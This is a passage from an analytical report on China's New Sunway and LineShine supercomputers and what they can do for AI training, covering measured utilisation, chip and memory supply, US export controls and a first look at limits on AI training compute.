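3. The average over the batch is an estimate of the molecule's energy, and the software adjusts the network's parameters to lower it.

The local energy is

*E*(*x*) = sum over *x′* of *H*(*x*, *x′*) × *ψ*(*x′*) / *ψ*(*x*)

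where *H* describes how strongly the physics connects two configurations. No choice of *ψ* can give an average energy below that of the molecule's true lowest state, so a lower energy always means a better answer. The network needs no examples to learn from.

This makes the work much easier to spread over a machine like New Sunway than language-model training. These networks are usually small enough for every node to hold a complete copy, so the nodes can work on separate configurations and combine their results with an all-reduce, without the all-to-all exchanges that slowed BaGuaLu. Much of the time also goes into computing the local energies, because each configuration connects to many others. Language models have no equivalent of this step. The run is good evidence that a program can keep most of New Sunway busy at once, but we can infer very little from it about how fast the machine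 would train a chatbot.

### An accelerator card from Sunway's designers

Some of the people behind the Sunway machines have also worked on separate AI chips, which plug into a server as GPUs do. *SW-IntraCC* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Sunway AI accelerator card and a way to speed up its internal communication. Two of the co-authors work at NRCPC, the centre that builds the Sunway supercomputers.

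The card's processor appears related to the SW26010-Pro. It has one management core and four core groups, each with 32 compute cores in a 4 × 8 grid. As in the SW26010-Pro, the compute cores have a small local memory that programmers must fill explicitly. But the chip also has dedicated circuits for matrix multiplication, and it replaces New Sunway's slow DDR4 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI GPUs use. Each core group has about 15 GB of HBM, for a total of 60 GB per card. The card must be installed in an ordinary server, and the team tested it in one with an Intel processor.

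Zhao and colleagues used the training of LLaMA-70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model design from Meta, to find out what slowed the card down. The setup had 16 servers with eight cards each, 128 cards in all. Each server handled five of the model's 80 layers and passed its results to the next. The eight cards in a server worked on different text, and the four core groups in each card split the matrices of every layer among them.

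Each card in this arrangement holds a sixteenth of the model, or about 4.4 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, these would need 70 GB, more memory than the card has. The software therefore presumably divides the optimiser state among the eight cards, as ParO did on New Sunway, which would reduce the requirement to about 24 GB per card.

Because the four core groups share each layer, they must constantly exchange intermediate results. Zhao and colleagues calculated that these exchanges total 240 GB per card in every training step. Communication took up more than 20% of the training time. The team also reports that at least half of the computing resources sat idle because the card couldn't calculate and communicate at once. This is hard to reconcile with communication taking just over 20% of the time, unless the idle figure covers only the parts of a step around each exchange.

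The old method passed data around a ring in three rounds, and the host server started and synchronised every round. For an exchange of 8 MB, each round took 25 microseconds to start, 15 to synchronise, 5 for other overhead and only 20 to move the data, so three rounds took 195 microseconds. In the new method, each core group writes its data to memory that all four can read, then fetches what it needs from the others. The server starts and synchronises the exchange only once, so the total falls to 25 + 15 + 3 × (20 + 5), or 115 microseconds.

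The measurements agree well with this calculation. At 8 MB, the speed rose from 34.1 to 57.3 GB/s. The gain was largest at 4 MB, at 2.15-fold, and only 1.28-fold at 32 MB, where moving the data takes longer than the overhead. Zhao and colleagues then merged the exchanges with the calculations before and after them, so that the cores could work while data was arriving. This improved communication performance by another 59%.

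All of these tests used one card in one server, so the benefit for the 128-card cluster has to be estimated. At the measured speeds, the faster exchanges would cut the time spent on the 240 GB from about 5.7 to 4 seconds per step. If communication takes 20 seconds out of every 100, consists entirely of these exchanges, and gets the full 59% gain, the 100 seconds would shrink to about 89, a useful but modest improvement.

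The paper is the best evidence that anyone has run large language model training on Sunway chips of any kind since BaGuaLu. It doesn't show that a model was finished, and 128 cards are a very small cluster by current standards.

### LineShine puts the matrix hardware inside the processor

LineShine has no connection to the Sunway line. According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center designed and built it with partners, beginning in 2023. A small pilot system was running by 2025. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* reports tests of a program on 256 nodes of an "LS pilot system", the same number of nodes as in one LineShine cabinet.

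The full machine has 22,680 nodes, each with two LX2 processors and no GPUs. The centre has not disclosed the LX2's manufacturer. Each LX2 has 304 cores that use the Arm instruction set, which most mobile phones also use. Each core has its own matrix unit, a circuit that multiplies small blocks of numbers at once, like the tensor cores in an Nvidia GPU. A program can therefore switch between ordinary code and matrix multiplication without sending data to another chip.

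| | SW26010-Pro | LX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 390 | 304 |
| FP64 peak | 14.03 TFLOPS | 60.3 TFLOPS |
| FP32 peak | 14.03 TFLOPS | 120.6 TFLOPS |
| FP16 and BF16 peak | 55.3 TFLOPS | about 240 TFLOPS |
| High-bandwidth memory | none | 32 GB |
| Ordinary memory | 96 GB | 256 GB |
| Fastest memory bandwidth | 307 GB/s | about 4,000 GB/s |
| Processors in the whole machine | about 107,000 | 45,360 |

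An LX2 with its data in HBM needs only about 60 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak, compared with 180 for the Sunway chip and 295 for an H100. Memory bandwidth should therefore rarely limit the LX2's speed if the data fits into 32 GB.

Training data usually doesn't fit in the 32 GB, which is also split into eight 4 GB pieces, each next to a cluster of 38 cores. In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 450 GB/s when a cluster read its own piece. The speed fell to 230 GB/s for another piece on the same half of the chip, 170 GB/s for one on the other half and 45 GB/s for one on the node's other processor. Ordinary memory delivered 125 GB/s at best. Programmers on LineShine therefore have to plan where to put their data, as programmers on New Sunway do.

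The network may also have a similar weakness. Each node can send 1.6 terabits per second, so if half of the machine sent data to the other half at full speed, the network would have to carry about 18 petabits per second. Dongarra gives the capacity between the two halves as at least 3.5 petabits per second. If the real figure is close to that minimum, LineShine has about a fifth of the full bandwidth at the top of its network, almost the same share as New Sunway. A mixture-of-experts model with experts spread across the machine would then have the same problem as BaGuaLu.

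### First on HPL, fourth on HPL-MxP

LineShine entered the TOP500 in June 2026 in first place, with 2.198 EFLOPS on HPL. This is 80% of its FP64 peak and about 21% more than El Capitan's score. According to IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026), it ranked fourth on the lower-precision HPL-MxP benchmark, with 7.92 EFLOPS.

IT-Online calls the 3.6-fold gain between the two tests comparatively modest and correctly attributes it to the lack of low-precision accelerators. The LX2 is only four times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, so better software could not raise the gain much for a program limited by arithmetic. El Capitan's GPUs gain about ninefold. LineShine reached 72% of its 10.9-EFLOPS 16-bit peak on HPL-MxP. It is a scientific machine with decent AI hardware, whereas an AI cluster uses chips that trade most of their FP64 speed for more 16-bit arithmetic.

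LineShine's high-bandwidth memory also helps with scientific computing. The machine also leads the HPCG ranking, a benchmark on which slow memory lowers performance, with 22 PFLOPS. That is 3.7 times New Sunway's result under the official rules, though LineShine's FP64 peak is less than twice as high.

The machine drew 42.2 MW on HPL. Dongarra puts the power of an LX2 at 690 watts, so the processors would account for about 31 MW. The rest presumably goes to memory, the network and other equipment. An H100 uses about as much power as an LX2 and has four times the peak 16-bit performance.

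LineShine kept first place with the same score on the next list, in November 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that none of the ten fastest machines changed position. Only 27 new systems joined the 500, the fewest since the list began in 1993, because AI data centres are taking most of the new hardware.

### A model that fills in satellite images

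In LineShine's best-documented AI run, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct satellite images from compressed versions thousands of times smaller. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a model that has learned what the Earth looks like should be able to restore much of the detail in a new image from its compressed version. The model is a transformer that starts from random noise and refines it into an image, guided by the compressed version, the place and the date.

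The model has 6.3 billion parameters, all of which are used in every calculation. The team trained it in BF16 on 20,480 nodes, about 90% of the machine. These nodes have a combined peak of 9.83 EFLOPS, and the training sustained 1.543 EFLOPS, or 15.7% of that peak.

The other figure in circulation, 2.16 EFLOPS, is less useful because Zhang and colleagues define it as the speed of the model's calculations alone, without communication or reading data. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as a peak reached in end-to-end training, and Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer* repeats it as a peak. The gap between the two figures means that communication and reading data took up about 29% of each step.

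LineShine's 15.7% is lower than BaGuaLu's 22%, which may be only 17% if recomputation is not counted. Zhang and colleagues calculated the number of operations from their model's design, and their reported figures allow a rough check of what they included. The full machine processed 252 million tokens per step (here a token is a small patch of image data). At six operations per parameter for each token, a step needs about 9.5 × 10^18 FLOP, which would take 6.2 seconds at 1.543 EFLOPS. Their other timings imply a step of about 6.6 seconds. The difference could come from the operations that compare tokens with one another, but it is too small to include a second forward pass, which would have brought the total to more than 8 seconds.

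LineShine's utilisation was a little lower than BaGuaLu's even on the most favourable comparison. This is disappointing, because a dense model is much easier to spread over a machine than a mixture of experts. Zhang and colleagues kept the heaviest exchanges within one half of a processor, where four groups of cores can communicate through shared memory, and kept each set of optimiser states within four nodes. Their program needed no all-to-all exchange across the machine.

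The likeliest reason is that the software is still young. On a single node, the team's first version, which used the vendor's mathematical library, took more than ten times as long per step as the final one:

| Version | Time per step for the 6.3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Vendor's library | 51.31 seconds |
| With better use of high-bandwidth memory | 26.32 seconds |
| With new code for the vector and matrix units | 7.68 seconds |
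| With faster communication | 6.12 seconds |
| With less waiting for PyTorch | 4.98 seconds |

The first version must have used only about 2% of the node's peak. Some of this inefficiency came from PyTorch, the standard software framework for training. Before each calculation, PyTorch chooses the right routine and sets aside memory. When the calculations run on a GPU, another processor handles these steps, so they usually go unnoticed. On LineShine they took about 24% of the time until the team moved them to a separate thread. A laboratory that installed PyTorch on LineShine and started training without changes like this would use very little of the machine's capacity.

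### Did the satellite model learn?

Zhang and colleagues measured speed over only 20 training steps and averaged the last ten. They also report that, in a longer comparison starting from the same partly trained model, the full machine reached a certain level of error after 50 steps, while four nodes hadn't reached it after more than 5,000. They conclude that training on the full machine improves how the model learns as well as the speed.

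The comparison doesn't support that conclusion very well. If every node processed the same number of tokens in both cases, four nodes handled about 49,000 tokens per step, so 5,000 steps covered 246 million. The full machine processes slightly more than that in a single step, so after 50 steps it had processed about 50 times as much data, and its lead is unsurprising. A fair test would give both runs the same amount of data, and the one with many small steps might well do better.

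Still, the 50 steps show that the software can reduce a model's error while running on almost the whole machine. They took about five and a half minutes and used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which is within the range estimated for BaGuaLu's published learning curve.

Unlike the BaGuaLu team, Zhang and colleagues also tested what their models could do. With images compressed about 6,100-fold, their method raised a standard measure of similarity to the original from 0.59 to 0.92, where 1 means identical. They then trained a small classifier to recognise land cover types from the reconstructed images. Its accuracy ranged from two percentage points below to three points above that of a classifier trained on the originals. All of these accuracy scores are multiples of 1/96, so the test may have used only 96 images, and differences of this size would then amount to two or three images. The paper doesn't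 link these quality tests to the full-machine run.

### How large is LineShine as an AI machine?

At peak 16-bit speed, LineShine is equivalent to about 11,000 H100s. At the speed of the satellite run, it matches about 3,900 H100s running at 40% utilisation and would take 75 days to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP. The comparable figure for New Sunway is about 3,000 H100s.

Zhang and colleagues compare LineShine with other large training runs. MegaScale, a system for training language models, sustained 2.17 EFLOPS on 12,288 A100s, an Nvidia chip from 2020. ORBIT-2, a climate model, reached 4.1 EFLOPS on 65,536 AMD GPUs, with about the same utilisation as LineShine. LineShine's utilisation was far higher than that of an earlier attempt on Japan's Fugaku, the best-known supercomputer without GPUs, where 16,384 processors reached about 2% of their peak performance.

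The two largest AI data centres, Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.1 million H100s, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). That is more than 190 times LineShine's peak.

### One model, two Chinese machines

*Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows a rare direct comparison between LineShine and a Chinese machine with accelerators. The team trained the same materials-science models on LineShine and on CNIS, which has about 45,000 accelerators.

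Zhou and colleagues' models predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Chemists can calculate these from quantum mechanics, but so slowly that they can only simulate small systems for short times. A trained network gives almost the same answers much faster. The team used 473 million atomic arrangements, including examples from crystals, molecules and catalysts.

The forces make the training unusual. A force is the rate at which the energy changes when an atom moves:

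force on an atom = −∂(energy) / ∂(position of the atom)

The software must therefore differentiate the network once to predict the force. To train on the error in that force, it must differentiate the result again, with respect to the parameters. Zhou and colleagues say this doubles the computation and memory. They also had to train in FP32, because 16-bit formats would make the forces too inaccurate for a stable simulation.

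The models are mixtures of experts in which each atom's chemical element determines which experts process it. This is simpler than a language model's learned router because the assignment never changes during training.

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Speed on LineShine | Speed on CNIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.47 billion | 0.56 billion | 0.86 EFLOPS (17.5% of FP32 peak) | 0.75 EFLOPS (25.4%) |
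| 11.5 billion | 2.89 billion | 1.20 EFLOPS (24.4%) | 1.05 EFLOPS (35.5%) |

LineShine was slightly faster on both models, and since it used only about 41,000 processors, it was also faster per chip. The accelerators reached a higher share of their peak speed. Both machines did better with the larger model, probably because large matrix multiplications take up more of its computing time.

This result makes LineShine look better for AI than it is, because scientific processors compete best in FP32. Accelerators for language models gain most of their advantage in formats of 16 bits or fewer. LineShine's FP32 peak is half its BF16 peak, yet the atomic model reached 1.2 EFLOPS in FP32 and the satellite model only 1.54 EFLOPS in BF16. The satellite run clearly left much of the processors' 16-bit speed unused, so better software could raise LineShine's training speed considerably.

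The atomic model is also the largest training job among these runs. At the throughput Zhou and colleagues report, LineShine would need about ten hours to train the larger model once through the 473 million arrangements. Ten hours at 1.2 EFLOPS is about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is more than 25 times the upper estimate of the compute used for BaGuaLu's learning curve, but about a seventh of what GPT-3 needed.

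### A simulated brain is not a trained model

*CerebroSim* (2026) used LineShine to simulate a brain with 100 trillion synapses, a "brain-scale" number that is easy to confuse with BaGuaLu's. Dongarra reports that the simulation included 86 billion neurons, ran on 18,432 nodes and reached 24.44 PFLOPS.

The program simulates how electrical signals spread through a brain network based on medical data. It is not trained to predict text or perform a task, and its synapses are parts of the simulated brain, whereas BaGuaLu's 174 trillion parameters belonged to a mostly untrained language model. Its workload also differs from language-model training because it spends most of its time looking up which neurons each signal reaches. As a result, it used only about 1% of the nodes' peak FP64 performance.

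Several of the other projects in Dongarra's report use AI. One combines AI with physical simulation to search ten trillion possible drug compounds, and another uses an AI model of the atmosphere for 30-day forecasts. None of them is a large language model. This fits the machine's purpose, since its designers built it for science, with AI as one of the tools.

### Most of China's AI computing is elsewhere

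Supercomputers like these are a tiny part of China's capacity for AI. A Chinese official put the country's "intelligent computing" capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). If this means 16-bit peak speed, as such figures usually do, LineShine's share would be about 0.4% and New Sunway's about 0.2%, and the year's growth would be equivalent to adding another LineShine every two to three days.

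Clusters of accelerators almost certainly provide most of this capacity. The best-known Chinese designs include a 100,000-card system from the computer maker Sugon and Huawei's Atlas 950, which links thousands of the company's Ascend AI chips. It is less certain that these two account for most of the domestic effort, because the official total doesn't separate Chinese accelerators from Nvidia's or list what each cluster does. But there are documented training runs on Chinese accelerators outside the Sunway family. Besides the atomic models on CNIS, Zhang and colleagues list RingMoE, a satellite-image model with 14.7 billion parameters that its developers trained on 512 Ascend 910 chips.

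## Are these machines beyond the reach of sanctions?

American export controls probably can't stop China from building another New Sunway, or even another LineShine, because each takes only a few thousand silicon wafers. But it would be too strong to call these machines sanction-proof, because the factories that make Chinese processors depend on foreign equipment, and LineShine's developers haven't disclosed who made its processor or its fast memory. The controls matter much more to AI companies, which need hundreds of thousands of chips.

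### From finished chips to foundries and tools

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. These goods include American products anywhere in the world and some foreign products that rely on American parts or technology.

Supercomputers became a target of US export controls in February 2015, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) named the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. NUDT had built Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 with American processors, and US officials believed that the machines supported work on nuclear explosives. Tianhe-2 ran on Intel chips. Although the notice doesn't mention Intel and provides for case-by-case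 review of licence applications, the United States refused to let Intel supply more. The refusal blocked only finished chips, so it did not stop TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors.

In June 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* added the computer maker Sugon, three related chip companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology. It described Sugon, the Jiangnan institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's exascale development, and said that a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff owned the Jiangnan institute. The notice doesn't mention Sunway, but China had three exascale projects (Sugon's, NUDT's Tianhe-3 and Sunway), so the Jiangnan institute almost certainly belonged to the Sunway one. The new entries were subject to a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse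 a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The notice also showed that such lists can be evaded, since NUDT had kept buying goods under another name, from four addresses that weren't on the list.

In April 2021 the United States added seven Chinese organisations to its Entity List, including Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai centre that designed TaihuLight's chip, as well as the supercomputing centres in Wuxi, Jinan and Shenzhen (Federal Register, 2021). In a statement from the U.S. Department of Commerce (2021), Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputers vital for developing nuclear and hypersonic weapons. The listing came too late to stop New Sunway, which ran a program on 107,520 processors that year. LineShine is a better test of the sanctions, because its development began in 2023, about two years after the Shenzhen centre was listed.

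The rules of October 2022 went further, requiring a licence for anything subject to US export rules that will go into a Chinese supercomputer, whoever owns it. A machine counts as a supercomputer if it can reach 100 PFLOPS in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). LineShine's FP64 peak is 27 times the FP64 threshold. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make for such a machine with American technology, which in practice prevents the leading foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) from supplying them. They also restrict sales of American manufacturing tools to Chinese factories that make processors at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Since December 2024, exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China have also needed a licence.

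The newest rules mostly concern foundries. The Economic Observer's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026) explains that since January 2025, foundries outside China have had to presume that any processor at 16 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. A Chinese designer could overcome that presumption if BIS classified the chip as harmless, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. On 19 November 2026, a new rule ended the transistor-count exemptions for Chinese designers. Makers of phone, car and networking chips now need a BIS classification or a licence for each new product.

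The same rule restricts remote access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to close this loophole. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The rule also formally scraps most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

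None of this changes much for the supercomputing centres, which have been under stricter rules since 2022. It may still affect them indirectly, because Chinese companies that lose their foreign foundries will compete for the same Chinese production lines.

Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told the New York Times that the United States should control CPUs more strictly, both their export to China and their manufacture for the Chinese market, as reported by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg (2026). The existing control on AI chips already covers some CPUs, because it depends on performance, with a main threshold score of 4,800. The SW26010-Pro scores only about 900, but the LX2 reaches about 7,700 in its 8-bit integer mode, so a foreign company would already need a licence to sell China a chip like the LX2. Goodrich's argument applies better to ordinary server processors.

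### Foreign ideas in a Chinese design

Neither machine's instruction set, the list of basic commands its processor can carry out, is wholly Chinese in origin. The Next Platform describes the Sunway family as "inspired" by the Alpha 21164, an American processor of the 1990s, though its designers have presumably changed a great deal since their first chip in 2006. The LX2 uses Armv9, from the British company Arm. TechSpot calls this the notable exception to LineShine's domestic technology.

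This dependence gives foreign governments little power over existing machines. An instruction set is essentially a document, and nobody can take it back from engineers who already have it. Britain or the United States could keep future versions from China, but existing LX2 processors would keep working and their makers could produce more.

Design software is a more serious dependence. Engineers need it to lay out billions of transistors, and the market is dominated by two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and a US-based division of Siemens. For several weeks in mid-2025 the United States stopped them from selling to China without a licence, then lifted the restriction. Dongarra doesn't name the design software used for the LX2 in his description of the chip, so this may be the least visible foreign contribution. Losing access would hurt the next chip more than the present one, since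 a finished design needs little further work in the software.

### Who made the Sunway chip?

The Next Platform reports that SMIC, China's largest foundry, made the SW26010-Pro on its 14-nanometre process and the older SW26010 on its 28-nanometre process. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The article takes its description of the chip's architecture from the BaGuaLu paper but gives no source for the foundry. The Next Platform's journalists had assumed a 14-nanometre chip in February 2021, when they were still guessing how such a machine could be built, so the figure may have started as an estimate.

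Examining the SW26010-Pro itself would give much better evidence of how it was made. TechInsights, a company that cuts chips open and studies them under electron microscopes, has done this with a processor from another Chinese designer, Loongson. *Loongson 3A6000 CPU Advanced CMOS Process Analysis* concludes that SMIC probably made that chip with a 12-nanometre process, which shows what Chinese CPU designers can get made at home. But Loongson's chips are on sale, while Sunway's supercomputer processors apparently are not. Until someone obtains an SW26010-Pro, the evidence supports only the conclusion that it was probably made by SMIC at about 14 nanometres.

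### Is the LX2 a Huawei chip?

Dongarra, who inspected LineShine in person, writes that the LX2's exact model, fabrication process and manufacturer "are not stated". The press has been less careful. Peddie, in *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs*, calls the processors Huawei's. The one relevant fact in his article is that the project's first phase used 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* cites Peddie for the attribution, so the two reports aren't independent evidence. The same Tom's Hardware article notes that the centre names no vendor, but the headline of another of the site's articles calls the cores Huawei-designed.

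LineShine also uses Huawei's Kunpeng mathematical library and its software for passing messages between nodes. Together with the pilot servers, this makes some Huawei involvement likely. But the libraries could be useful on any Arm processor, and a supercomputing centre might well test its programs on available Arm servers while waiting for a different chip.

Even if Huawei designed the LX2, we wouldn't know who made it. TrendForce (2025) relayed conflicting reports about another Huawei server chip, the Kunpeng 930. By one account, TSMC of Taiwan made the computing parts with its 5-nanometre process and SMIC made the part that handles input and output. Other reports pointed to a different manufacturer.

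Tom's Hardware suggests "by elimination" that SMIC makes the LX2 on its 7-nanometre-class process, because China can't legally use TSMC. But a legal ban doesn't prove that no TSMC chips reached China, as the reports about the Kunpeng 930 show. LineShine also does more than three times as much FP64 arithmetic per watt as Fugaku, which has 7-nanometre chips from TSMC. The LX2's matrix units probably account for much of the difference, but a 14-nanometre chip could hardly be this efficient. The LX2 is therefore probably at least a 7-nanometre-class chip, and SMIC is the most likely maker.

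### Old lithography and large chips

Lithography machines print a chip's pattern onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China. Chinese foundries use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, also mostly foreign, and expose the finest layers several times. This works, but each extra step costs money and can introduce defects.

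TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found that SMIC had made it with DUV machines, using a process called N+3 (*Can China even build data center AI chips?*, 2026). But its analysts expect low yields (the share of chips that work) for large data-centre chips and don't consider N+3 a viable way to make them. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, places the process closer to the 7- and 6-nanometre generations than to 5-nanometre ones. He expects SMIC's further progress to come mainly from better chip design and from packaging several pieces of silicon together.

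Simple arithmetic shows why success with phone chips doesn't carry over. If defects fall at random and 75% of chips with an area of 100 mm² work, then a chip of 600 mm² works only if all six of its 100 mm² parts do:

0.75^6 ≈ 0.18, or 18%

If 90% of the small chips worked, the result would be 53%. Makers can still use some damaged chips by switching off the faulty parts. The supply-chain source quoted by the Economic Observer says Chinese AI chipmakers commonly sell reduced configurations of chips that miss their full specification. The LX2's unusual 38 cores per cluster might result from a similar method, with a few spare cores on each die to replace bad ones.

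Sanctions on chipmaking tools mainly limit growth. A factory that already has its machines can keep using them as long as it can get spare parts and repairs. New production lines need more tools, and SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in November 2026 that popular ones took 16 to 24 months to arrive and scarce ones longer. He blamed an industry-wide rush to expand, so export controls aren't the only cause.

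### Memory may be the weakest point

New Sunway's DDR4 memory is slow but easy to buy, since both Chinese and foreign companies make it. The whole machine needs about 10 petabytes, which is a large order for a common product. By choosing DDR4, the designers gave up a lot of speed but avoided the part that is now hardest for China to get.

LineShine needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), with eight stacks on each of its 45,360 processors. That makes about 363,000 stacks holding 1.45 petabytes, as much as 18,000 H100s hold. The three established HBM manufacturers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The project's leaders haven't named their supplier. A city official quoted by Peddie claimed "complete self-reliance and controllability across the entire stack", which would imply Chinese HBM, but neither the official nor Peddie offers any evidence about the memory.

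The HBM stacks are unusual. Each holds only 4 GB, compared with 16 GB per stack in an H100, yet delivers 500 GB/s, which is fast for an older type of HBM. They could be an early Chinese product or a special order. They could also be foreign, since development of LineShine began in 2023, more than a year before the United States restricted HBM exports, and the project had time to stockpile them.

Getting enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for another machine may be harder. Lin Meibing, an analyst interviewed by the Economic Observer, considers HBM the worst bottleneck in China's AI chip supply, ahead of advanced manufacturing. He says that Nvidia and foreign cloud companies have reserved nearly all of the 2027 output of HBM3E, a recent generation, and that supplies of the older HBM3 will shrink too. He expects Chinese chip designers to turn to domestic memory makers such as CXMT.

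The network is probably a smaller problem. The Next Platform suspects that New Sunway uses a modified version of InfiniBand, a technology that now belongs mainly to Nvidia, but calls this "just a hunch". LineShine's network, LingQi, is a proprietary Chinese system with four layers of switches, and Dongarra reports that only one layer uses optical links. This limits the need for fast optical modules, whose signal-processing chips often require 7- or 5-nanometre manufacturing and have just lost their exemption from US licensing. LineShine's switches probably combine many links of 100 gigabits per second, which need much less advanced chips.

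### How many wafers does a supercomputer take?

There is no published size for the SW26010-Pro, so any estimate has to assume one. Suppose it covers 600 mm², which is large for a processor. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 90 such dies (individual pieces of silicon), after subtracting the incomplete ones around the edge. New Sunway's 107,000 processors would then need:

107,000 ÷ 90 ≈ 1,200 wafers if every die works

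1,200 ÷ 0.5 = 2,400 wafers if half of them do

If the dies measured 400 mm², the first figure would be about 750 wafers, and at 800 mm² it would be about 1,650. Dongarra reports that each LX2 has two computing dies. The table is based on the assumption that these also measure 600 mm², and it includes a hypothetical LX2 machine with the same peak 16-bit speed as Colossus 2. The earlier estimate put Colossus 2 at 676,000 H100s.

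| Machine | Computing dies | Wafers at full yield | Wafers at half yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Sunway | 107,000 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| LineShine | 91,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| LX2 machine as fast as Colossus 2 | 5.5 million | 62,000 | 123,000 |

The Economic Observer reported that SMIC's monthly capacity at the end of September 2026 was equivalent to 1.1168 million 200-millimetre wafers, which have the same total area as about 496,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers in the table. New Sunway's 2,400 wafers would use less than 0.5% of that capacity, or under four hours of production.

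That comparison is too generous, because most of SMIC's lines make older kinds of chips. But if only 1% of the capacity could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, that would still be about 5,000 wafers a month, enough to supply New Sunway in two weeks. Even at the 18% yield in the earlier example, LineShine would need only about 5,700 wafers, which a government that wanted one more supercomputer could obtain.

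Matching Colossus 2 would be much harder. At half yield, making the processors would take all of that 1% of SMIC's capacity for about two years, or about ten weeks if a tenth of its capacity were suitable. Either way, SMIC would have to turn away its other customers for advanced chips, and the machine would need about 22 million stacks of HBM. Its processors would also draw about four times as much power as the H100s.

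SMIC has little room for such an order. It was using 97.3% of its capacity in the third quarter and had slowed its own development work to finish urgent orders. Lin says customers have reserved nearly all of China's advanced production for the first half of 2027, and that substantial new capacity will come only in the second half.

### Did the controls fail?

Peddie argues that the sanctions failed because they were meant to prevent China from building a credible exascale system out of domestic parts, and LineShine proves it could. The sequence of events supports him. The United States listed the Shenzhen centre in 2021 and restricted the whole category of machine in 2022, and the centre took first place in 2026. But Peddie largely takes it on trust that the parts are domestic, and it remains unproven that the processor and the HBM were made in China.

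Whether this counts as failure also depends on what the sanctions were meant to do. Raimondo promised to stop China from "leveraging U.S. technologies" for its military, and a machine built without American technology is consistent with that goal. But the 2019 notice gave exascale development as a reason for listing Sugon and the Jiangnan institute, so American officials presumably hoped to slow that development.

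Sanctions may have slowed Chinese supercomputing a little. The HPL speed of China's best known machine rose 11-fold between TaihuLight in 2016 and New Sunway in 2021, but only doubled in the next five years, with LineShine. American progress also slowed, without any sanctions. El Capitan is only about a third faster than Frontier. Supercomputers everywhere have become harder to speed up, and funding has moved to AI, so sanctions can explain at most part of China's slowdown.

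The argument that the controls work is stronger for AI, where the number of chips and their efficiency matter more than one machine's rank. Chinese technology companies had been getting around import limits by renting computers abroad. According to the Economic Observer, their planned and installed overseas training clusters totaled nearly 100,000 cards, mainly Nvidia's B200, with a combined 16-bit peak about 20 times LineShine's. Some suspended or changed their overseas projects after the November 2026 rule.

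The rule is also speeding up the move to domestic suppliers. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports that the chip designer Biren has replaced the affected components and services with Chinese or in-house alternatives. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company's Qwen team was already training its next model on Alibaba's own chips, but he expected computing power in China to be scarcest in 2027 and 2028.

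China might not be able to replace the overseas clusters as quickly as official figures suggest. At the growth rate in those figures for "intelligent computing", the clusters' capacity equals only about eight weeks of new installations. But the figures may include many imported chips, and China's own factories would have to make the replacements on production lines that are nearly full.

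## What would such machines mean for an agreement that limits AI training?

New Sunway could reach 10^24 FLOP, one proposed limit on AI training, in about ten days, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take it more than 13 years. An agreement would therefore have to cover machines like it if the limit were low, but could almost ignore them if it were high. No such agreement exists, but researchers have proposed rules for one that are detailed enough to test on New Sunway and LineShine.

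### What inspectors would count

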